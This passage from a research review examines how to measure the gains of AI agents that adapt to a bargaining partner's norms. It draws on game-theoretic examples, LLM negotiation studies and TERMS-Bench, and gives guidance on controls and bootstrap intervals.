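Partners may change their behavior once they know an agent adapts. Stastny and colleagues argue that this creates a trade-off between robustness and exploitability. A robust agent reaches good outcomes with partners that follow different norms. An agent is exploitable if it gives its partner a reason to insist on a different norm.

The argument assumes an asymmetric bargaining problem in which each norm's policies form an equilibrium. It also assumes that when the norms clash, some other outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for neither. Each player must follow the norm it prefers, because the limits on payoffs when norms clash may not hold otherwise.

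In the concert game, player 1 prefers the norm "always B" and player 2 prefers "always S". When these norms clash, the equilibrium argument given earlier limits player 1 to 2 points per round and player 2 to 1, the lower of each player's payoffs in the two equilibria. If player 1 becomes adaptive and follows its partner to S, player 2 earns 2, more than its limit. This is possible only because player 1's new policy is not in equilibrium with a partner that accepts B, since that partner would do better to insist on S.

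Over 20 rounds, for example, if player 2 accepts B, player 2 earns 20 points and player 1 earns 80. If player 2 insists on S and player 1 adapts after one failed round, each earns 38.

"Exploitable" here means only that, once the pair has settled on S, player 1 can no longer hold its partner to the norm that player 1 prefers. The pair is still in equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching.

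Communication doesn't remove the limits, though it may help the players reach them. For example, the players could agree to choose B in a third of rounds and S in another third, and to mismatch deliberately in the rest. Player 1 would average 2 points and player 2 would average 1. Neither would gain by insisting on its own norm, because each would earn the same by accepting its partner's. The pair would get 3 points per round instead of the 0 that two stubborn agents get, but would give up 2 of the 5 points available.

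An agent can also be flexible but biased, drawing its favorite norm more often. Suppose player 1 draws B 80% of the time and S 20% of the time until it finds a match. With an adaptive partner that draws both equally, it ends at B in 80% of episodes instead of 50%, and its average payoff after matching rises from 3 to 3.6. But with a partner that always chooses S, it averages four failed rounds before matching, compared with one for an unbiased agent.

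The reply to the exploitability argument is that some flexibility is still better than no deal. Stastny and colleagues point out that owners who expect negotiations to break down have an incentive to add norms beyond the one they prefer. Player 1, for example, would rather have 2 points at S than nothing. This reasoning assumes the partner's policy is fixed, but in the exploitability argument the partner can choose its policy in response. Which argument matters more depends on whether partners can learn that an agent is adaptive and change their own agents in time.

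### Informing one side can help the other

An adaptive agent has to learn something about its partner, so one might expect the better-informed side to gain. Cosentino and colleagues tested this in their study of car sales by giving some agents knowledge of the other side's preferences. This is different from knowledge of its norm. A seller may know that the buyer cares most about price without knowing which division of the gains the buyer considers fair. No agent in the study had an assigned fairness norm.

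In the main experiment, two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms, including price, delivery date, vehicle model and warranty. The experimenters drew new private weights for both sides in each trial and scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract). Informed agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with instructions to use them as leverage and never concede them without getting something in return. Each of the four conditions had 100 trials. The last column of the table is illustrative and counts failed negotiations as zero.

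| Who was informed | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Joint welfare | No deal | Joint welfare including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% | 0.95 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% | 0.97 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% | 0.87 |
| Both sides | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% | 0.99 |

Informing both sides raised joint welfare from 1.096 to 1.148, but the buyer received all of the increase and the seller ended up slightly worse off. Informing only the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The evidence for the buyer's gain is stronger than the evidence for the seller's loss, because the gain is more than three times its standard error and the loss is less than twice its own.

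When failures are counted and only the seller was informed, the buyer's average was 0.56, about the same as the 0.57 with no information, and the seller's average fell from 0.39 to 0.31. But the higher failure rate with an informed seller may be due to chance. Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-R1, and the failure rate was 10% with an informed seller and 11% without one. The buyer again gained from the seller's information, by 0.070, and the seller lost 0.016. When both sides were informed, both gained.

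The agents understood the lists. By the midpoint of the negotiation, informed buyers identified the seller's main priorities with over 70% accuracy. But the agents had difficulty getting something in return for their concessions. When an agent moved its offer towards what it thought the other side wanted, it typically did no better on its own priorities, or did worse.

When buyers and sellers wanted different options for terms such as the vehicle model or warranty, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior were not compensated through the price, which differed on average by less than $1,000 depending on which side gave way. The final price depended much more on the first price either side proposed than on how much the two sides cared about price. Experiments that compare the two sides' gains should therefore also vary who makes the first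 offer.

Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to write down what they would concede and what they would ask for in return before each offer. When both sides were informed, this requirement raised the failure rate from 13% to 20% and brought the deals no closer to the Pareto frontier. The basic instructions may have contributed to the concessions, because they told every agent that making a deal was important and that any deal better than walking away was worth having. An adaptive agent with similar instructions might concede for the same reason, whatever its partner's norm.

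### Measuring the division and the partner's response

The first quantity to report is each player's gain over its own baseline, meaning its payoff with adaptation minus its payoff without.

The second is the partner's gain from becoming rigid. Here a rigid agent is a fixed-norm agent that insists on the norm its owner prefers. To measure this gain, the experimenter keeps the adaptive agent the same and replaces a flexible partner with a rigid one. A positive gain means that the adaptive agent rewards rigidity. The rigid script from Smithline and colleagues' tournament could serve as the rigid partner.

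The third is welfare after partners have responded. The experimenter lets the partner's owner choose the agent that does best against the adaptive one, then measures both players' payoffs again. If the first player's owner can respond too, the process continues until neither owner wants to switch agents.

### A choice between rigid and adaptive agents

A small example shows how much these responses can matter. Two principals each choose a rigid or an adaptive agent to play the concert game on their behalf. A rigid player 1 always chooses B, and a rigid player 2 always chooses S. The payoffs come from the announcement protocol described earlier, so adaptive agents lose no rounds searching.

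| | Player 2 rigid | Player 2 adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 rigid | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 adaptive | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both agents are adaptive, either principal would gain by switching to a rigid one. Player 1's payoff would rise from 3 to 4, or player 2's from 1.5 to 2. If both principals switch at once, they get nothing. The two stable combinations have one rigid agent and one adaptive agent, and each principal wants the other's agent to adapt.

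The next table gives the change in welfare when player 1's principal replaces a rigid agent with an adaptive one.

| Player 2's agent | Total before and after | Change in total | Smaller payoff before and after | Change in smaller payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays rigid | 0 → 4 | +4 | 0 → 2 | +2 |
| Changes from rigid to adaptive | 0 → 4.5 | +4.5 | 0 → 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Stays adaptive | 5 → 4.5 | −0.5 | 1 → 1.5 | +0.5 |
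| Changes from adaptive to rigid | 5 → 4 | −1 | 1 → 2 | +1 |

An experiment with a rigid partner would measure a gain of 4 points. If player 2 was already adaptive, the same change lowers the total, which falls further if player 2's principal responds by becoming rigid. In that case, player 1's payoff drops from 4 to 2. The egalitarian score rises in every row, so in the last two rows adaptation helped by the egalitarian score but not by the total.

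Each principal's best choice depends on how common rigid partners are. If a fraction q of partners are rigid, a rigid player 1 averages 4(1 − q) and an adaptive one averages 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q. Adapting is better for both players when q exceeds one third. Adaptation therefore becomes less attractive as it spreads, because more partners then give way to a rigid player.

Owners can already make their language-model agents tougher through instructions. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the patience each agent was told to show affected the division of surplus far more than the model's capability did. This instructed patience need not match the owner's real loss from delay. When the real loss was 30% of a deal's value per round, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if their instructions put it at only 10%. Tougher instructions did not always raise earnings, however. When the real loss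 was 10%, accurate instructions were best on average for all nine sellers, and five of the nine models did better as buyers if their instructions made them less patient than their owners. The study changed only one side's instructions at a time and left the case where both owners choose instructions to future work.

### Making rigidity unprofitable

An adaptive agent can discourage rigidity by cooperating less with rigid partners. Suppose that in the example above, adaptive agents match a rigid partner's choice in only 70% of rounds and deliberately mismatch in the rest. A rigid player 2 then earns 1.4, less than the 1.5 it would earn by adapting, and a rigid player 1 earns 2.8, less than the 3 it would earn by adapting. Adapting is now better for each principal whatever the other does, so both adapt and the total is 4.5.

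This policy wastes welfare if a partner stays rigid anyway. An adaptive player 1 and a rigid player 2 would earn 2.8 points between them instead of 4. The threat also works only if principals know about it before they choose their agents.

DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021) developed an algorithm with a similar aim, Lead and Follow Fairly (LAFF), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*. LAFF first learns the best reply to its partner. If that reply earns less than a fairness threshold, LAFF tries to enforce a fair outcome instead, with punishment if necessary. Its fair outcome maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over what each could secure alone. DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, when LAFF can enforce this outcome and the game is long enough, a partner that insists on an unfair bargain can't profit from doing so.

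They also paired eight algorithms with each other in 11 games of up to 200,000 rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1. One opponent, Bully, demands the largest share it can enforce, and another, Q-learning, learns whichever reply earns it the most. The totals in the table are sums of the published averages.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 0.83, 0.74 | 1.57 |
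| Bully | Q-learning | 0.91, 0.63 | 1.54 |
| LAFF | LAFF | 0.77, 0.74 | 1.51 |
| LAFF | Bully | 0.55, 0.61 | 1.16 |
| Bully | Bully | 0.48, 0.44 | 0.92 |

Bully with Q-learning and LAFF with LAFF produce almost the same total but divide it very differently. Both pairings are equilibria, meaning neither owner would gain by switching to another of the eight algorithms. Two Q-learners have the highest total in the table, but this pairing isn't an equilibrium, because player 1's owner could raise its payoff from 0.83 to 0.91 by switching to Bully.

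With Bully in the second seat, LAFF earned 0.55 by resisting, while Q-learning earned 0.68 by giving in. Bully earned 0.61 against LAFF and 0.85 against Q-learning, so LAFF removed the incentive to bully. But LAFF also took the larger share when its partner gave in. When it played Q-learning, LAFF earned 0.90 and Q-learning earned 0.66, almost the same division as between Bully and Q-learning.

In a simulation where successful algorithms became more common, LAFF took over the whole population on average. DiGiovanni and Tewari measured success by the lower of an algorithm's average payoffs in the two seats, which favors algorithms that treat copies of themselves fairly. Owners who always occupy the stronger seat might choose a different algorithm.

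LAFF has a single fixed standard of fairness, which is the main difficulty for norm adaptation. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that this may prevent it from cooperating with partners that follow other reasonable standards. In the concert game, for example, LAFF's fair outcome is (2.44, 1.78), which the players reach by choosing B in two rounds out of nine and S in the rest. An egalitarian partner that always chooses S gives LAFF, as player 1, only 2, so LAFF would stop following it and switch to its own mixture. The two would then match in seven rounds out of nine, and each would earn 1.56 instead of 2. To detect this mistake, an experimenter needs to test the agent with both a bully and a partner that sincerely follows another norm, and report the two results separately.

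## Checking that norm adaptation caused the gain

An adaptive agent can outscore a fixed-norm agent for three reasons. It may have worked out its partner's norm from the partner's behavior. It may have switched norms until one worked, without learning what its partner wanted. Or it may have conceded more, which helps with any stubborn partner. The welfare gap can be the same in all three cases, but an agent that only concedes fails with a partner that also concedes, and an agent that only switches is slow when there are many norms to try.

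### A control for each explanation

An experimenter can separate these explanations by running three more agents in the same games with the same partners. One is told the partner's norm, one switches norms without observing the partner, and one always yields by following the norm that favors its partner. The table illustrates how they would score as player 1 in the 20-round concert game, alongside an adaptive agent that redraws from two norms after each mismatch.

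| Player 1's rule | Player 2 always chooses S | Player 2 always chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Is told the partner's norm | 1 | 1 |
| Redraws after each mismatch | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Switches at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always yields (chooses S) | 1 | 0 |

When a partner insists on S, an agent that simply yields scores as well as one that recognizes the partner's norm. An experiment in which every partner insists on the norm it prefers therefore can't distinguish recognition from concession. To tell them apart, the experiment also needs partners whose norm favors the adaptive agent, such as a player 2 that always chooses B.

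A stricter version of the random switcher replays the switches that the adaptive agent made with a different partner. Both agents then switch at the same times, so any advantage of the adaptive agent must come from responding to its current partner.

That response could still be trial and error. Testing with only two norms can't rule this out, because after a single mismatch the agent can infer that its partner follows the other norm. With four norms, an agent that recognizes its partner's norm after one mismatch loses 0.75 rounds on average, while one that picks again uniformly at random loses three. Random picking also lands on the partner's norm at the first switch 25% of the time, so a much higher rate is evidence of recognition.

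Stastny and colleagues' adaptive agents redrew their norms at random, so their gain in the concert game came from trial and error. An agent that always yielded could not have gained as much with both kinds of partner. In the asymmetric Coin Game, however, the inequity-averse player 1 outscored the adaptive player 1, so those scores are no evidence that adapting is better than conceding for player 1.

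### A simulated counterpart with a known hidden type

Language models have no list of norms to inspect, so experimenters have to identify the mechanism through controlled comparisons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, designed TERMS-Bench, the price-haggling benchmark discussed earlier, for such comparisons. The counterpart is a program, so the experimenters know exactly why it behaves as it does. Its hidden type consists of a price limit, a degree of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive.

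In each round, the counterpart responds to the agent's offer in three steps:

1. It rejects any price beyond its limit. Otherwise it accepts with a probability that rises with the quality of the offer, its own urgency and the time elapsed. The agent's recent concessions also affect this probability, in a way that depends on the counterpart's stance.
2. If it doesn't accept, it may walk away, but only in the later rounds and only if the offer is beyond its limit.
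3. Otherwise it makes a counteroffer, moving part of the way from its last price towards its limit.

The size of that move depends on the counterpart's hidden type. If the agent hasn't conceded recently, a neutral counterpart of average urgency covers about 26% of the remaining distance. With the default settings, a conciliatory one covers 36% and an aggressive one 16%, before random noise. A language model then puts the decision into words but can't change it.

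Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models on the same scenarios, with 1,800 episodes per model. The episodes covered three situations (an ordinary negotiation, one with a more urgent counterpart, and one where no deal was possible) and six kinds of counterpart behavior, with 100 episodes for each combination. They were balanced between buyers and sellers and between agents that opened and those that responded.

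The experimenters also calculated a reference policy, the best way to bargain with this program. It tracks the correct probability of each hidden type and works backwards from the last round to find the best action. GLM-5.1 obtained 76.8% of the reference policy's surplus, the highest share of any model, and GPT-4o-mini obtained 22.2%.

The models were poor at judging their counterparts. In the published figures, they identified the correct stance 39% to 46% of the time. By an illustrative calculation, always guessing "aggressive" would have been right in about 41% of episodes, because one of the six kinds of counterpart was aggressive 80% of the time. The stronger models' errors about the counterpart's hidden type stayed level or grew over ten rounds, even though each round gave them more evidence.

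Models with more accurate beliefs did not necessarily earn more. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of the 13 models but only a middling surplus. All 13 also earned less from counterparts whose messages reflected their true stance than from counterparts with the same pricing rules and neutral messages. The difference ranged from 0.009 to 0.072 of the available surplus and was distinguishable from zero for nine models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their bargaining brittle. An experimenter could easily mistake such a model's overreaction to its partner's messages for understanding.

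### Inference, uncertainty and control

To find out where the missing surplus went, Zhang and colleagues compared four conditions. The base agent had to infer the counterpart's type. A second agent received a summary of the correct probabilities in every round, and a third learned the true type. The reference policy was the fourth. If U is average utility, the shortfall splits into three parts:

U(reference) − U(base) = [U(probabilities) − U(base)] + [U(true type) − U(probabilities)] + [U(reference) − U(true type)].

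The first bracket is the inference component, the gain from replacing the agent's beliefs with correct ones. The second is the uncertainty component, the gain from learning what correct beliefs still leave uncertain. The third is the control component, the loss that remains because the agent bargains badly with the information it has. The table gives each component as a share of the model's shortfall. The control figures for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 and the uncertainty figure for GPT-4o-mini are calculated as 100% minus the other two components.

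| Model | Share of reference surplus | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.9% | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 65.9% | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.2% | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini bargained badly even when it knew the counterpart's type. The other three models gained much more from learning the true type than from receiving correct probabilities.

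The inference component can be small even when the agent's own inference was poor, because correct beliefs may have little value with that counterpart or the agent may be unable to use them. A negative inference component means the agent did worse with the correct probabilities than without them, perhaps because the extra text disrupted its bargaining.

A negative control component means that the agent told the true type did better than the reference policy. This can happen because the agent knows the type, while the reference policy has only probabilities over types. The control component can therefore hide mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 may have bargained imperfectly but gained more from knowing the type than it lost through its mistakes.

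Much of that knowledge was probably the counterpart's price limit. In a separate test with GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues disclosed the counterpart's decision rules, general behavior, urgency and stance, but not its limit. Surplus rose from 0.558 to 0.636, about 19% of the improvement from full disclosure. The other 81% came from the limit, since an agent that knows the limit can offer a price just inside it.

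### Applying the split to norms

In a study of norm adaptation, the partner's norm would replace the hidden type. Both players should know the payoffs in every condition, as they did in the 2021 experiments, so that disclosing the norm doesn't also disclose a price limit.

Suppose a partner follows one of four equally likely norms for 20 rounds, and a single mismatched round reveals which one. An agent that redraws its guess at random after each mismatch scores 0.85. An agent that uses the correct probabilities guesses in the first round and matches from then on, so it scores 0.96. An agent that is told the norm scores 1. The split therefore depends on whether the reference policy is given the norm or must infer it.

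| Reference policy | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent not told the norm (0.96) | 100% | 33% | −33% |
| Best agent told the norm (1) | 75% | 25% | 0% |

The agent makes no mistakes with the information it receives, so its control component should be zero. It is zero only when the reference policy is also given the norm, so a reference policy that includes the norm is the better choice for a study of norms.

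The uncertainty component in this example is the loss from the first guess. No adaptive agent can recover it without communication or earlier observations, so an experimenter shouldn't count it as a failure to infer the norm.

The split doesn't rule out concession, so the agent that always yields is still necessary. Telling some agents the wrong norm is also useful. If their scores don't fall, they weren't using the information, and a higher score in the informed condition must have another cause, such as a longer prompt.

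### Counting policies instead of pairings

Even with the right controls, a difference between conditions may be due to chance. Suppose an experimenter trains ten policies for each seat and plays every possible pairing. This gives 100 scores from only 20 trained policies, and one bad policy lowers ten of those scores. Wolski and colleagues warn that a few bad training runs can make a whole method look poor.

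The effect on the margin of error can be large. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 between player 1's policies, 0.1 between player 2's policies, and a further 0.1 between individual pairings. The standard error of the average is then

√(0.1²/10 + 0.1²/10 + 0.1²/100) ≈ 0.046.

Treating the 100 scores as independent gives √(0.03/100) ≈ 0.017, which is less than half the correct value. Playing more games per pairing doesn't solve this, because the first two terms shrink only when the experimenter trains more policies.

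*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) paired five trained models on each side in all 25 combinations, with 200 games per combination. It calculates its intervals from the 25 averages, but acknowledges that they may be too narrow because the combinations share models.

Bootstrapping can respect this structure if the experimenter resamples the policies. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of training methods for language-model agents, does this in two stages. It first resamples training runs and then resamples test items within each run, because results from the same run share a trained model. For cross-play, the equivalent procedure is:

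1. Draw ten of player 1's policies with replacement, and separately ten of player 2's.
2. Build the table of pairings from these draws. A policy drawn twice counts twice.
3. Recalculate the adaptive score, the baseline and the ceiling from the same draws.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

An adaptive policy and a fixed-norm policy from the same training run should stay together in every draw. *RSD-Poker* (2026), which compares poker policies, applies the same principle to game situations. Both policies must use the same resampled situations, since drawing situations separately for each policy would change the variance of the difference.

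Ten policies per seat may still be too few for reliable bootstrap intervals. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that these intervals often miss the true value with few training runs, and recommends at least 100 runs for each combination of algorithm and environment. That takes a lot of compute, so smaller studies should publish every policy's score and treat their intervals as approximate.

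Experiments with existing language models have a different limitation. Zhang and colleagues ran each model once per scenario with settings that minimize randomness. Their margin of ±0.014 for Claude Opus 4.6 measures how much its score would vary across other scenarios of the same kind, not across other models. For claims about language models in general, the sample is 13 models, several from the same developer.

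### Uncertainty in the recovered share

The baseline appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the recovered share. If a resample has a low baseline, both the welfare gap and the room for improvement increase, so part of the error cancels. Resampling the numerator and denominator separately loses this cancellation.

Suppose the baseline is 0.2, the adaptive score is 0.6 and the ceiling is 1, each with an independent standard error of 0.05. The recovered share is 50%. Resampling the numerator and denominator together gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points for this share, and resampling them separately gives about 10. The difference between the two standard errors would be larger if the adaptive agents and the ceiling agents faced the same partners.

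No resampling method helps when the ceiling is close to the baseline, as in the Coin Game mismatch, where they differed by 0.03. If the standard error of that difference were 0.05, the difference would be negative in about 27% of resamples, and the recovered share would jump between large positive and large negative values. Experimenters should report the share only when the interval for the difference lies well above zero, and otherwise report only the welfare gap.

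### Which runs the 2021 experiment kept

An interval reflects only the policies kept in the analysis. Stastny and colleagues report four training and selection choices that could have changed their estimates.

| Choice | Agents affected | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding utilitarian runs that learned the egalitarian outcome | Tit-for-tat agents in the concert game | Raises the gain from adaptation |
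| Discarding runs in which no agent learned to collect coins | LOLA agents in the asymmetric Coin Game | Raises the measured loss from mismatched norms |
| Labeling runs by norm after training | LOLA agents in both asymmetric games | Direction varies by game |
| Tuning for self-play | All agents | Direction unknown |

Discarding some utilitarian runs matters most for the norm adaptation results. In those runs, agents trained to maximize the sum of payoffs in the concert game learned to choose S instead of B. Such agents coordinate with an egalitarian partner by accident, so keeping them would have raised the fixed-norm baseline. Keeping them would also have made some adaptive agents less flexible, because both of their norms would have led to S.

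Stastny and colleagues don't state what proportion of the utilitarian runs learned S, so this example assumes a fifth. The table ignores rounds lost to searching and shows the scores when player 1 is the adaptive agent.

| Player 2's training | Fixed-norm score, runs discarded → kept | Adaptive score, runs discarded → kept | Welfare gap, runs discarded → kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0 → 0.20 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0.80 |
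| Utilitarian | 0 → 0.20 | 1 → 0.84 | 1 → 0.64 |

Discarding these runs is defensible if the aim is to study agents that really follow different norms, but it overstates the benefit for a company that trains a utilitarian agent and deploys whatever results.

The choices that affected only LOLA agents can't have changed the measured gain from adaptation, because the experiment had no adaptive LOLA agents. Those choices do affect how serious normative disagreement appears. If 10% of runs were incompetent and any pair containing one earned nothing, 19% of cross-play pairings would fail regardless of their norms. Keeping those runs would shrink the difference between matched and mismatched pairs by 19%. But it would also make separate training look more harmful than it is, since only 10% of self-play pairs would fail, compared with 19% in cross-play.

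A study that drops incompetent runs should apply the same exclusion rule to adaptive and fixed-norm agents, just as it should for technical failures. Otherwise, the exclusions alone could change the welfare gap.

Labeling runs after training can bias the comparison in either direction. In the concert game, grouping LOLA agents by the outcome they settled on almost guarantees that same-label pairs will coordinate and different-label pairs won't, which exaggerates the label's effect. In the asymmetric Coin Game, where most runs were egalitarian, the labels understate the harm from a real difference in norms.

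The effect of tuning for self-play is harder to assess. It probably made the norms more distinct, which would lower the mismatched baseline and raise the gain from adaptation. But it may also have made agents depend on the habits of their training partners. An adaptive agent could then mistake an unfamiliar partner's habits for a different norm, which would lower its score and reduce the gain.

An experimenter could measure the effect of tuning by choosing the settings twice, once by self-play and once by cross-play, and comparing the welfare gaps. The final comparison should exclude the policies used to choose the settings.
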